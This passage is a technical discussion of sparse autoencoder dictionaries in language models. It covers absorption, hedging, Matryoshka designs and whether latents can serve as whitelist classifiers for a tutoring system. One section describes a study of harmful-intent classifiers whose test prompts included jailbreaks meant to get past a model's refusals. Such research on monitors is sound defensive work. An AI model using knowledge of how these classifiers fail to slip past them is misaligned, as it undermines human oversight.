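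Neither hypothesis supports the argument for resolution-dependent concepts. If the finest latents are the true features, the finest resolution is privileged and premise 3 is false. If the latents are composites, they have boundaries that the network's atomic features lack, and premise 2 is false in the sense relevant to the argument. The argument therefore works only if the network has no basic set of features.

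Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that the world has one natural decomposition into simple concepts. For example, Smith finds no obvious answer to whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it is also unclear whether a network should give it a separate feature or a variation on the "dog" feature. The strong feature hypothesis says that a network's whole computation consists of operations on linear directions, each of which stands for something a person can understand by itself. Smith accepts that networks represent many things this way but doubts that they represent everything this way.

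Some of Smith's other objections concern how networks compute. A program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step. The counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input, so nobody could interpret it by collecting the inputs that raise it. A chess program may move its knights correctly without any component that represents the rule, because many smaller procedures together produce legal moves. A latent's role can also vary with context. In small models, Smith found latents that seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular kind of sentence, but the examples that activated these latents most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific.

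Smith wrote in a later review that the post should have been more confident, and described sparse autoencoders as useful for approximation and exploration, not for finding the "ground truth" variables of a model. This is a reason to distrust premise 2, since an approximation can have boundaries that match nothing in the network. But it does not establish the conclusion, because the chess program has a sharp boundary between legal and illegal knight moves even though no single component contains it, and a network could separate mathematics from accounts in the same way.

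Shi and colleagues distinguish the features that generate the data from the features that the network represents. If rain and umbrellas are separate generating features but occur together so often that the network stores them as one direction, a dictionary with a single latent for both would describe the network accurately without matching the generating features. Researchers therefore need evidence about the network's representation before they can call a merged or split latent an error.

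### Features that form a circle

So far, features have been single directions that are present to a greater or lesser degree. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. A feature that can't be separated in either way is irreducible.

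Points on a circle are irreducible, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles, and that the larger Mistral 7B does so for days and months. The researchers then tested whether networks use these circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations with the same part from another problem had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activations.

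A dictionary could describe a circle with a few latents along the axes of its plane, but two of them would have to be active for most points. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents, each covering a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this in autoencoders trained on points from a plain circle. The loss could keep falling until dozens of latents were in use. If only the nearest latent were active for each point, the largest reconstruction error would be 71 per cent of the radius with 4 evenly spaced latents, 38 per cent with 8 and 13 per cent with 24.

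Here premises 1 and 3 are true and premise 2 is false. Where each arc ends depends on the number of latents, and the circle itself has no division there. If mathematics shaded continuously into bookkeeping in the network's activations, the argument's conclusion would be correct for mathematics, but not because of splitting. The designer would have to draw a line somewhere between the two with any method.

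Michaud and colleagues also worked out how continuous features could distort a large dictionary. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving it n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so n is proportional to i^−(1+α)/(1+β). When α is larger than β, the number of features that receive any latents at all grows only as

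N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about 5.4 times as many features, because the common continuous ones would take most of the new latents. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

The researchers don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, which may be more realistic, the loss levelled off early and the autoencoders did not tile the shape.

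### A boundary found without a dictionary

A network can represent the seven days of the week in a circle without treating the points between them as meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this without a sparse autoencoder in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They averaged the activations for each day in Llama-3.1-8B, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and, at an early layer, moved the network's activation along the curve in equal steps.

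The network's output hardly changed while the activation was near a day, but changed quickly between days. The researchers also measured how strongly a small change at the early layer affected a late one. This sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes.

Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the arcs between the days represent time of day, with late Monday lying close to Tuesday. They did find shifts of this kind, as Engels and colleagues had, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the network predicted for a train's departure, but moving it off the curve,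 in the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, activations clustered around the seven days and left the arcs empty.

This is evidence that a network's concepts can have boundaries that don't depend on the dictionary's resolution. A larger dictionary might divide the circle into 7 arcs or 70, but the jumps in the network's behaviour would stay in the same places. However, the days of the week are a favourable example because they have seven separate names. When the researchers removed those names from the possible outputs, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. It was also less consistent in the older GPT-2 XL. Mathematics has no such fixed list of members, and nobody has mapped its boundaries in this way.

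### Boundaries that depend on a level

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if it means that the boundary depends on the level someone chooses, not that there is no boundary. For example, "San Francisco" can mean the city or the metropolitan area around it. Oakland is outside the city but inside the metropolitan area, so whether it is in San Francisco has a definite answer once it is clear which meaning is intended.

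Human categories work at several levels too. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), compared levels such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People tended to name objects at the middle level, which Rosch called basic, and recognised them fastest there. The basic level is the most general one at which members still share many attributes and a similar shape. The other levels also have boundaries, and a kitchen chair belongs to all three categories.

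Rosch's work also shows that the privileged level of a category can depend on who uses it. Her team expected "maple" and "oak" to be basic, but for their participants the basic level was "tree". Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts on dogs or birds identified them at a more specific level about as quickly as at the basic one. For a school, "mathematics" may be the obvious level because it appears on the timetable, but the timetable plays no part in the autoencoder's loss.

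Some classifications cut across each other instead of forming levels from coarse to fine. The philosopher John Dupré, in *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981), points out that the lily family, as botanists then defined it, included onions and garlic. Botanists had good reasons for this grouping, although cooks have good reasons to separate onions and garlic from ornamental lilies. Dupré argues for what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that both groupings can reflect real similarities and that the choice between them depends on the purpose. He denies that there is one correct classification, but not that things really have the properties by which people classify them.

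Dictionaries also contain classifications that cut across each other. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) studied how dictionaries represent years and found that most dictionaries had some latents that responded to a decade and others that responded to a final digit. The year 1987 shares a decade with 1982 and a final digit with 1977, so neither grouping is a finer version of the other.

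The tutor's category has the same problem, since dividing it into finer topics did not separate the gravity derivation from the gravity essay. The designer has to choose what to divide the category by, as well as how finely to divide it.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the main opposing view. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but most of its effects on its surroundings can be predicted from its temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects these summaries to be the concepts people ordinarily use, and many kinds of learning system to arrive at roughly the same ones.

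Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise with what they call natural latents, which are variables in a probability model rather than units of a dictionary. One example is the bias of a die that is rolled many times. The rolls are independent of each other once the bias is known, and the bias can be estimated about as well if one roll is missing. Any variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent of the rolls, and any two such variables carry approximately the same information. This leaves a learner little freedom in choosing such a summary.

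If mathematics is a natural abstraction, its boundary is largely a fact about the world, and a network trained on enough text should learn something close to it. There is some evidence of convergence in the dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found that their base64 latent had a counterpart in a second network, with a correlation of 0.85, and that a latent for DNA sequences had one with a correlation of 0.92. They had previously found a base64 neuron in networks with a different design. The poor agreement between dictionaries in Paulo and Belrose's experiments is evidence against convergence, although the autoencoders could have caused the disagreement.

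The hypothesis is a good reason to reject the claim that concepts have no boundaries. It helps less with choosing a boundary, because a natural latent is always a summary of some chosen collection. A summary of what many dogs have in common differs from a summary of what many labradors have in common, and both can be natural. Some permitted categories may not be natural at any level. For example, the tutor's entry admits the explanation of a theorem but excludes a biography of Newton because a school wants it to, and a different learner would have no reason to draw the line there.

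### What is left for the designer to choose

A whitelist is affected because the dictionary does not determine the intended level, which is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion. This claim follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Dictionaries of different sizes give different boundaries, and their sizes don't show which boundary is intended. The claim holds even if premise 2 is false and the network's concepts have good boundaries.

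| If the network has | Dictionary size affects | The designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Very fine true features | How many of them share a latent | Which ones count as mathematics |
| A smaller set of atomic features | Which atoms a latent combines | Which combinations to permit |
| A continuous feature | Where each latent's arc ends | How far along it to permit |
| Natural abstractions at several levels | Which levels have a latent | Which level the entry should follow |

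A perfect method would leave the last column unchanged. Two schools might use the same tutor and dictionary but need different boundaries. One might want the tutor to help with all mathematics, and the other only with algebra because a teacher covers the rest. The network is identical in both schools, so no discovery about its features could show which boundary is correct for each. A better method could only make the dictionary more likely to have latents for each school's chosen boundary, and each school would need its own labelled passages to check whether it does.

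## Whether some dictionary size matches a given permitted category

Suppose a school has decided what counts as mathematics and has labelled a thousand passages to match. The tutor's designer can then use a dictionary of any size, even one that doesn't suit other purposes, if a latent or short list of latents in it stays within the school's limits on false permissions and false refusals. Nobody seems to have searched for such a dictionary to build a whitelist, but several groups have compared latents with labelled categories in much the same way.

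### The first-letter sweep

For their spelling task, Chanin and colleagues searched the published Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of the network at several levels of sparsity. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the network's activations and picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Picking it with a one-latent sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results.

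No dictionary matched the linear probe. Sparsity largely determined which kind of error a latent made. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in dictionaries with a high L0. The average F1 was highest in between, at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second.

Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best setting varies by letter. Rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at around 30 to 50. A designer permitting words that begin with "z" would therefore need a different dictionary from one permitting words that begin with "s". If the same is true of subjects, the best dictionary for knot theory may be a poor one for algebra.

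Longer lists helped only a little. Once the list for the letter L had its lower-case and capital latents, each further latent added less than 0.01 to F1. Larger dictionaries did not help. In one test, the researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, raised the latent for another letter to its usual level, and checked whether the network now named the new letter. These edits worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with dictionaries of 65,000, and the smaller dictionaries also had higher F1 scores. Even with 16,000 latents, the network's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

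### More tasks and more sizes

The spelling test is narrow and covers only two dictionary sizes. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks for properties they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a small classifier to each latent and kept the latent whose classifier had the lowest cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes most. On GPT-2 Small, the best latent's score generally improved as the dictionary grew. Allowing more active latents per token also helped at first, but scores were worse at 512 active latents, where many latents fire on a large share of all text.

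This is the best evidence that a larger dictionary brings a designer closer to a match, but a latent can do well on the test and still be unsuitable for a whitelist. The classifiers read each latent's value before the TopK step sets all but the largest values to zero, so a latent could score well on text where it would be inactive. A larger dictionary also offers more candidates, and the best of many can score well partly by luck. Gao and colleagues say that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

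*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, using Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example from the category higher than a random example from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

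| Study | Network | More latents | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Somewhat worse | Best in the middle |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Generally better | Better, then worse |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Almost no effect | Better |

The disagreement about L0 may come partly from the use of different measures. F1 is calculated at one cut-off, so a latent that fires too readily scores badly. AUC covers every cut-off, and a designer can often repair such a latent by raising its threshold. The disagreement about size is harder to explain, but all three results are averages, so a larger dictionary could improve thirty categories and worsen thirty others without changing the result. The tutor's designer has only one category to get right.

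### Latents compared with probes

There is a simple reason to expect a linear probe to do well against a single latent. In an autoencoder that sets negative values to zero, latent i exceeds a threshold t of zero or more exactly when

w_i · x + b_i > t

where w_i is row i of the encoder matrix and b_i is the latent's offset. A latent with a threshold is therefore itself a linear classifier. The only difference is that training for reconstruction set its weights, whereas the labels set the weights of a probe. With enough labels, a probe should do at least about as well as any latent, because training could have given it that latent's weights. (In a TopK autoencoder, the latent must also be among the k largest.) That no latent matched the probe in the first-letter sweep is therefore unsurprising, and the useful questions are how large the gap is and whether a list of latents closes it.

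Kantamneni and colleagues built their lists by ranking latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes and keeping the top 16 or 128. They trained a classifier on those latents and, for comparison, five kinds of classifier directly on the network's activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they then selected the method that did best on validation data. Adding the latent-based classifier to the options led them to select it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

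Latents also showed no advantage on a second network, Llama-3.1-8B. Across eight autoencoder designs on Gemma-2-2B, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those in the same researchers' earlier post.

All these classifiers read only the last token of a text, while the tutor's entry uses a latent's highest value on any token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), an Anthropic team reported a slight advantage for latents pooled this way on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents across tokens on 60 of their tasks, the share on which latents won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the competing probes still read only one token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent once they added probes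 that learn which tokens to weight most heavily, so more than half of the wins had come from reading the whole text, which a probe can also do.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested treating each latent as only on or off, which more closely resembles a whitelist entry. This made the latents worse classifiers in their experiments, although Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had used the same step, along with pooling and the whole dictionary, to beat single-token probes on safety-related datasets.

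In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Lewis Smith (who also questioned the strong feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined harmful intent, a category that a designer might well want to control. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 for validation. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained.

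A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on both sets. No single latent could fit even the training prompts, but about 20 together could, and they also classified new prompts of the same kind nearly perfectly. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

The autoencoder discards some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on its reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but only by about 0.002 on familiar ones. The loss on familiar prompts is too small to explain why no single latent could fit the training set. They suggest that the concept may not be a simple combination of a few others, or that the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The tutor's category could present the same difficulty, since it includes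 the explanation of a theorem but excludes a biography of the person who proved it.

Twenty latents would still be a short list by this reference's criterion, so the DeepMind result suggests that such a list can match a complicated category on familiar inputs. However, the researchers' classifier weighted the latents, and a whitelist entry cannot weight them.

### Single latents that do well

Some categories have a latent that matches them well. Kantamneni and colleagues searched a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the best one for each task, then had a language model describe that latent from text on which it fires.

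| Task | AUC of the best latent | Generated description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house |
| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and authors |
| News story is fake | 0.968 | Conspiracy theories, secretive organisations |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

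A designer who wanted to permit English text about living rooms would find a good match. But a high AUC does not guarantee a match, because AUC, unlike precision, does not depend on how common the category is. A latent that fires on 95 per cent of the passages in a category and 3 per cent of the others has an AUC of 0.96 when treated as either on or off. If one passage in a hundred belongs to the category, its precision is only 24 per cent.

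Another latent in the same dictionary is described as text with mathematical or programming notation, which would appeal to the tutor's designer. It was the best latent for three tasks on news articles, with an AUC of about 0.99 on each, and it perfectly separated short texts from long ones in a task on moral scenarios. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying texts by length in all four tasks. If the designer chose it for its description alone, the tutor might admit or refuse passages based on their length.

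### A thousand labelled passages

The choice between imperfect latents depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of the school's 1,000 labelled passages are mathematics and that the designer has three candidate entries.

| Entry | Mathematics permitted | Other passages permitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coarse latent | 190 | 110 | 63% | 95% |
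| One latent from a middle-sized dictionary | 150 | 5 | 97% | 75% |
| Eight fine latents | 176 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

If the school requires a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 85 per cent, only the list of eight matches the category. If it requires 95 per cent for both, no entry does. When no entry meets the limits, or several do, the school can compare entries by weighting their errors. The coarse latent makes 110 false permissions and 10 false refusals. If a false permission is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the latent's weighted error total is 110 × 10 + 10 = 1,110.

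| Entry | False permission costs 10, false refusal 1 | False permission costs 1, false refusal 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One coarse latent | 1,110 | 210 |
| One middle latent | 100 | 505 |
| Eight fine latents | 64 | 244 |
| Refuse everything | 200 | 2,000 |

The list of eight fine latents is best when false permissions are much worse than false refusals, and the coarse latent is then worse than refusing everything. The coarse latent is best when false refusals are much worse. The middle latent is never best because the list makes fewer errors of both kinds. If a false refusal has weight 1 and a false permission has weight r, the weighted error total is 110r + 10 for the coarse latent and 4r + 24 for the list. These are equal when r is about 0.13, so the school should prefer the coarse latent only if refusing a pupil's mathematics is more than about seven and a half times as bad as admitting something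 else.

The best resolution also depends on the mix of passages, so it can change even when the network, the dictionaries and the school's definition of mathematics stay the same. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 passages are mathematics, each entry keeps the same error rates, and false refusals still count ten times as much as false admissions. The weighted error total is then about 145 for the coarse latent and about 29 for the list, because there is much more non-mathematical text for the coarse latent to admit.

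### The selection argument

The designer found the eight fine latents by counting errors on labelled passages. The dictionaries supplied the candidates but did not indicate which size to use or which latents to list. If choosing both requires labels, then the labels define the permitted category and the dictionary only implements it. The same labels could train a linear probe, which would implement the category without a dictionary, so a designer who prefers latents needs some further reason to use them.

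This argument slightly overstates how far labels determine a category's boundary. A thousand labeled passages are a sample of the category, and many different boundaries fit all of them, just as several rules fitted Arbital's list of numbers. A classifier also has to handle passages that the examples don't cover. A list of latents does this with boundaries learned in reconstruction training, while a probe can use any direction in the network's activations. The dictionary could therefore improve on the labels if its boundaries tended to be sensible.

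This seems to happen in one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, CoLA, a collection of English sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. In a dictionary of a million latents, the researchers found one that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, including some sentences labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. On sentences where the label was wrong by that standard, the latent was more accurate than an ordinary probe.

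Here the latent matched the intended category where the labels did not. But this comparison favors the latent, because any classifier that fits the labels less closely has an advantage on the sentences where the labels are wrong. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate when judged by the majority verdict on all the sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues flipped some of the labels in their other datasets, latents did no better on average than logistic regression.

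### Whether latents need fewer labels

It is unclear whether a dictionary would help a school that can label only a few passages. Kantamneni and colleagues used training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and found that adding latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size. The result was the same when they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Smith and colleagues interpret the evidence slightly more favourably, saying that latents may have an advantage when labels are very scarce or very unreliable.

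A larger dictionary is likely to contain more latents that match a few labelled examples by accident. Suppose the designer has labelled five mathematical passages and five others, and that an irrelevant latent fires on a random tenth of all passages. The chance that it fires on all five mathematical passages and none of the others is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in a million. A dictionary of a million such latents would therefore contain about six that separate the ten passages perfectly by accident, while a dictionary of 16,000 would probably contain none. A designer who moves to a larger dictionary in search of a better latent may need more labelled passages to identify it.

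Testing also requires labels. The list of eight admitted 4 of the 800 non-mathematical passages, but with so small a count the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 in 800. To be 95 per cent confident that an entry admits fewer than 1 in 200 unsuitable passages, the school would need to test it on about 600 unsuitable passages that weren't used to choose it, and the entry would have to admit none of them. Testing a probe would require the same number. A good generated description may help the designer find a latent without any labels, but testing that latent would still take as many labelled passages.

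Better generalisation would be another reason to prefer latents, but in both studies they usually did worse than probes on unfamiliar data.

### Whether inspection justifies the dictionary

The best argument for latents is that a designer can read what they respond to. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers, so the linear probe's nearly perfect score is partly due to the dictionary.

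Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human-written and machine-written text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation, because the machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They also reached this conclusion without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the tokens on which it scored highest, which were also mostly punctuation. An ordinary probe exposed the bad labels in CoLA too.

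Inspection also depends on descriptions that may be wrong. The latent that identified places in Italy had a description about researchers and authors. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One automated method gives a high score to a far too broad description that covers every use of "stop". A good score may not even show that a dictionary has learned much. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

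A list of latents still has some advantage over a probe because it shows which latent admitted a passage, whereas a probe combines thousands of weights into one score. If the tutor accepts a biography of Newton, the designer can find the latent responsible, read other passages that activate it, and remove that latent from the list. With a probe, the designer would have to label some biographies as unsuitable and retrain the probe. Removing a latent is quicker, but the designer still has to test the shorter list on the labelled passages to see how many derivations the tutor now refuses.

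## Dictionaries that keep broad and narrow latents together

If one dictionary had a latent for all of mathematics and separate latents for its branches, the tutor's designer would not have to choose a dictionary size. Ordinary training works against this because an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only when another is, as Dorrell showed. Several groups have therefore changed how they train dictionaries.

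### Training on nested prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues call their design a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order, and the first part of the dictionary has to work without the rest. They trained their main examples, with 65,536 latents each, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

1. Choose five prefixes of the dictionary: the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.
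2. For each activation vector x, compute the latent values once and keep only the largest, as in any BatchTopK autoencoder.
3. Rebuild x five times, each time from the latents in one prefix.
4. Add up the five squared errors and adjust the weights to lower the total.

If M is the set of prefix sizes, the loss is

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over every m in M

where x̂_m is f_1(x)d_1 + … + f_m(x)d_m plus the decoder's constant. (A further term revives dead latents.) One of the first 2,048 latents affects all five errors, while one of the last 30,000 affects only the fifth. The early latents therefore do best by representing things that help with a great deal of text, and the later ones can specialise.

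The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first prefix contains the latent for words beginning with S, and the latent for "short" comes later. The activation for "short" is p + c, the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one. If the general latent fires, the first prefix recovers p but misses c, so its squared error is 1. If the general latent stays off because the later one has absorbed p, the first prefix recovers nothing and its error is 2. In a version with an L1 penalty, absorption would reduce the penalty by at most about 1.6λ across both levels. With λ = 0.00003, the value in Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, that reduction is negligible compared with the added error of 1.

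The protection against absorption depends on where the prefixes end. If the general latent and the specific one both fall within the first 2,048, every term in the loss includes either both of them or neither. The loss then doesn't penalise absorption between them, and absorption still lets the autoencoder use fewer active latents.

### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues compared their autoencoders with six other designs on the first-letter tests from SAEBench. The table compares a Matryoshka dictionary with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

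| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly less accurately, and training with five prefixes takes about 50 per cent longer. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its predictions got worse by about as much as with the other designs, at least at higher values of L0. On most measures, Matryoshka dictionaries stayed steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

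The same pattern appeared in a small network trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

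On 35 yes-or-no tasks about subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, Matryoshka dictionaries beat BatchTopK ones at every sparsity level tested. The classifier could use only one latent, which makes this the result closest to a whitelist entry. But Matryoshka dictionaries showed no clear advantage on networks trained to play chess and Othello, where the researchers could check latents against the true state of the board. Those networks may have had little hierarchy to preserve.

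For the tutor, a fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 would mean that far fewer refusals had to be fixed by searching for narrow latents. First letters were a favourable case, though, because they are common enough to appear early in the dictionary.

### Feature hedging

Each inner prefix is in effect a narrow dictionary, which makes it prone to what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. They show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has no room for a feature, it tends to mix some of that feature into the latents for correlated features. The reconstruction error causes hedging, which gets worse as dictionaries shrink, while absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as they grow.

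The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features, a parent p and a child c that occurs only with p. Suppose p occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with c on 10 per cent. A latent that points exactly along p reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses c in the second, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent towards c raises the error slightly on the first group and lowers it on the second. The table gives the tilt that minimises the average squared error, ignoring the sparsity penalty, for this case and for one with the two frequencies swapped.

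| p alone | p with c | Error if the latent points along p | Lowest error | Share of p and c in the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.96 and 0.29 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.76 and 0.65 |

In the second case, the latent represents the child almost as much as the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in either case. The child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

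Hedging can occur between features that are correlated but not hierarchical. In one experiment, the second feature could occur alone but was twice as likely when the first was present. A single latent mixed the two features under a weak sparsity penalty and separated them under a strong one. In another experiment, the features tended to avoid each other. The latent then included a negative component of the second feature, and strengthening the penalty did not change this. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features in both experiments.

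Either kind of correlation could cause trouble for the tutor. Suppose the first prefix has a latent for mathematics but is too small to include one for tables of figures, which often accompany mathematics and also fill pages of accounts. If the latent mixes the two in the proportions 0.96 and 0.29, a page of accounts and a word problem with a mathematics feature strength of only 0.3 both give it a value of about 0.29, so no threshold admits the problem and excludes the accounts. If mathematics and dialogue rarely occur together, the latent may subtract some dialogue, and a lesson written as a conversation could fall below the threshold.

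The researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and training it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. In one experiment with a single added latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

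On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. Bussmann and colleagues' first prefix has 2,048 latents, so the part of the dictionary that protects the broad latents is also the most prone to hedging.

### Balancing the two faults

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's latent and hedging adds it, so in principle the two can cancel. *Feature Hedging* gave each prefix's error its own weight and tested this on a parent with three children, each present in 15 per cent of the parent's cases. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix, the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. When the children occurred in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's cases, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, there was still slight absorption of the rarest child and hedging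 towards the most common one. Branches of mathematics differ much more in frequency, so a latent for mathematics might include some arithmetic while missing some knot theory.

On Gemma-2-2B, with five prefixes ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, they got better results on several tests by giving each prefix about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The smallest prefix then has about a third of the largest one's weight. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried favouring the larger prefixes and found that absorption got worse, but they weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added. With their usual five prefixes, the smallest would get only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight, so the two results are compatible.

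### Other ways to build in a hierarchy

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents but doesn't record which narrow latents belong under which broad ones. Other designs make more specific assumptions about how concepts are related.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, assume that concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Their autoencoder uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit, which picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the latent just used, so the next latent picked tends to point in a different direction.

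One test used an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed parent concepts into their children's latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept parents separate from children but pushed siblings' directions apart. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations unless the siblings were very similar.

The results are worse in language models. Cao and colleagues trained matching-pursuit autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and found that they rebuilt activations better than the other designs compared, but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. The algebra passage, with a component of 3 for mathematics and 4 for algebra, may explain why. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, the algorithm picks algebra first, then uses the mathematics latent for the remaining component of 3. If the dictionary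 also has a latent along the combined direction, that latent matches best, with a value of 5, and nothing remains for the mathematics latent. The algorithm therefore still lets a combined latent replace the mathematics latent whenever training produces one. Costa and colleagues say they built the design to study certain kinds of structure, not as a superior autoencoder.

The designer of a whitelist built on matching pursuit can run the algorithm for more steps after training, and each step can activate further latents. An entry that permits a passage when any listed latent fires can then permit more passages, even though its list and thresholds haven't changed.

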